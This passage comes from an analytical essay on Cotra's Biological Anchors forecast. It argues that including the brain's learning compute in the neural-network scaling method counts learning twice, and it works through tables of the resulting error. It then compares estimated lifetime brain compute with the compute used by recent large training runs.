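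1. Cotra starts with 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by 10, as an adjustment for how well people could design networks in 2020. The trained model therefore uses 1e16 FLOP/s when it runs at human speed.
2. Existing networks typically use 1 to 100 FLOPs per weight each time they run, and she expects the model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second. She settles on about 30 FLOPs per weight per second, which gives 3e14 weights.
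3. She estimates how many training examples a network with that many weights needs.
4. She multiplies the number of examples by the length of each one and by the compute for running the model.

As a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute for one subjective second, the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. P is the number of weights. K and α are constants that determine how the number of examples grows with P.

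Cotra considers the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Her median is about 1e31 FLOP for horizons of up to 17 minutes, 3e34 for horizons of up to a week and a half, and 1e38 for horizons of hours to decades.

Even the lowest of these is 10 million times her lifetime total, although both start from the same brain figure. The adjustment in step 1 accounts for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of a million comes from the amount of experience, because 1e31 FLOP at 1e16 FLOP/s is enough for 1e15 subjective seconds, or a million lifetimes.

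### Counting learning twice

The brain figure affects this formula in two places. A higher figure raises F, and it also means more weights, which raises the number of training examples. Cotra notes that a model with 10 times the FLOP/s therefore takes about 100 times the compute to train. Any compute for learning included in the brain figure thus has a much larger effect here than in the lifetime method.

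Suppose signaling takes 1e14 FLOP/s and the learning overhead is 10, meaning that learning takes 10 times as much compute as signaling. Together they take 1.1e15 FLOP/s. A forecaster wants an artificial network that takes as much compute to run as the brain does. For simplicity, assume the network runs once per second at 2 FLOPs per weight and needs 20 training examples per weight. Training takes 6 FLOPs per weight per example, of which 4 are for the backward pass.

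| | Using signaling only | Using signaling and learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | 1e14 | 1.1e15 | 11 |
| Weights | 5e13 | 5.5e14 | 11 |
| Training examples | 1e15 | 1.1e16 | 11 |
| Training FLOP | 3e29 | 3.6e31 | 121 |

The total of 3e29 FLOP already includes 2e29 for the backward pass, so a forecaster who counts only the brain's signaling still accounts for learning. To reach the higher total, a forecaster adds weights to account for the brain's learning, adds a backward pass for those weights, and then trains the larger network on 11 times as many examples.

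Cotra assumed that data grow more slowly than the network, with α at about 0.8, so the larger network needs only 6.8 times as many examples and training compute rises by a factor of 75 instead of 121. nostalgebraist's post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) discusses a DeepMind paper of the same name. In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton argued that the paper's results imply data should grow in direct proportion to the number of weights. The factor of 121 is therefore the better guide to the size of the error.

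| Learning overhead in the brain figure | Increase in lifetime total | Increase in training compute, α = 0.8 | Increase in training compute, data proportional to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | 75 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 250,000 | 1 million |

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a 121-fold error would shift a forecast by about three years, and a million-fold error would shift it by more than eight.

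The simplest way to avoid counting learning twice is to choose the network's size from the compute used for signaling. Another way is to skip FLOP/s and assume one weight per synapse. A brain with 1e14 synapses then corresponds to a network with 1e14 weights, however much compute the brain's learning takes.

The problem is also smaller if something other than FLOP/s determines the number of weights. In another of Cotra's methods, the genome anchor, the model has as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. The brain figure then determines the compute for running the model but not the number of examples, so including an overhead of 10 would multiply training compute by 11.

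### Systems that keep learning

If the system is meant to keep learning after its training, as a person in a new job does, the figure for the machine speed needed to run it must include learning. A system that learns the way the brain does needs the full 1.1e15 FLOP/s.

The forecaster can use the compute for signaling to estimate 5e13 weights, then add learning to the compute for running them. The added compute doesn't imply that the network needs more weights. Running the network with learning included would take 3e14 FLOP/s with backpropagation, or 1.1e15 FLOP/s with the brain's overhead of 10. The original training would take 3e29 FLOP in either case.

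The objection is stronger if the purpose of training is to produce the ability to learn. Cotra thinks a transformative model might need to pick up complex new skills over months or years, an ability that evolution gave to people. To practice this, the model would have to do its own learning during each training example. F should then include the compute for that learning, although the number of weights can stay the same. Training would take 3.3e30 FLOP, 11 times as much. This doesn't count learning twice, because the model's own learning corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime and the backward pass corresponds to evolution.

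Even the factor of 121 could be right for some designs, such as a network that learns from its context instead of by changing its weights. If this learning took ten extra FLOPs for every FLOP of signaling, and those FLOPs required extra weights, the network would have 11 times as many weights. But much of this learning consists of comparing tokens, which takes more FLOPs without more weights. A forecaster who includes learning when choosing the network's size is making a claim about how the network learns, and should defend that claim.

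### How Cotra handled learning

Open Philanthropy's *new report on how much computational power it takes* explains that Cotra's work draws on Carlsmith's analysis. Carlsmith's range includes learning, and Cotra uses the same central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s in both the lifetime and scaling methods. The figure suits the lifetime method, but in the scaling method she uses it to estimate the compute for running a trained model, which *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of her report, calls "inference mode". Her formula does not separate signaling from learning, so it may count some learning twice.

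The formula also has no separate term for the backward pass. If F covers only the forward pass, training compute comes out three times too low, which partly offsets the error from including learning. If half of the 1e15 FLOP/s is for learning, including it makes the result 3.5 times too high, and the two errors nearly cancel. If ten elevenths is for learning, including it makes the result 75 times too high, or about 25 times too high after the offset.

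Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse for transmission and learning together, so his range does not show which of these is closer. To correct Cotra's estimate, a forecaster has to go back to the individual operations and choose how many FLOPs to count for signaling.

If the brain figure includes learning that the training formula also covers, Cotra's whole range is too high, however wide it is. There are still reasons not to make too much of this bias. She allows for the model being about 1,000 times larger or smaller than her central estimate, and her medians for different horizons span a factor of 10 million. Her longer horizons are also partly meant for models that have to learn how to learn, for which including some of the brain's learning is justified.

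### Lifetime totals and recent training runs

The largest training runs now use more compute than most estimates of what a human brain uses in a lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP. It was the largest known run in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 1e27 FLOP by June 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, has since cited a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

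Some leading models use much less training compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 1e26 FLOP. A reply to that post notes that this does not rule out a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

The table divides these training totals by four lifetime totals.

| Lifetime total | Claude models at 1e26 FLOP | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
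|---|---|---|---|
| 3e22 (1 FLOP per synapse per second) | 3,300 | 17,000 | 33,000 |
| 3.3e23 (11 FLOPs) | 300 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 1e24 (Cotra) | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3e25 (1,000 FLOPs) | 3.3 | 17 | 33 |

Even with davidad's allowance for learning, all of these models took more compute to train than a brain uses in 3e8 seconds. To match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in that time, a brain would have to use about 33,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. A learning rule with ten hidden variables could require more, about 130,000, if every pair of variables had a joint effect on every variable. The simpler learning rules require far fewer.

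The comparison is good evidence that companies can now pay for as much computation as these estimates assign to growing up. It is much weaker evidence of what a system has learned. AlphaStar used about 1e23 FLOP in 2019, three times the lowest lifetime total in the table, to learn to play one video game. A small network trained on a lot of data can also use the same total compute as a large network trained on little.

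Cotra used earlier training runs as evidence against low estimates. She argued that if a run the size of AlphaStar's were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore gave almost no probability to estimates below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27. This raised her median for the lifetime method from 1e27 to about 1e28, which is ten times what GPT-6 Astra used.

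Her scaling estimates are still much higher than the compute used in any of these runs. The median for short horizons, 1e31 FLOP, is about 10,000 times the total for GPT-6 Astra. If ten elevenths of the brain figure represented learning that the training formula already covers, removing it would lower the median to about 1.3e29. If training compute grew fivefold per year, runs would reach that level in about three years and 1e31 in almost six. Both medians assume 2020 algorithms, so better algorithms would shorten both times.
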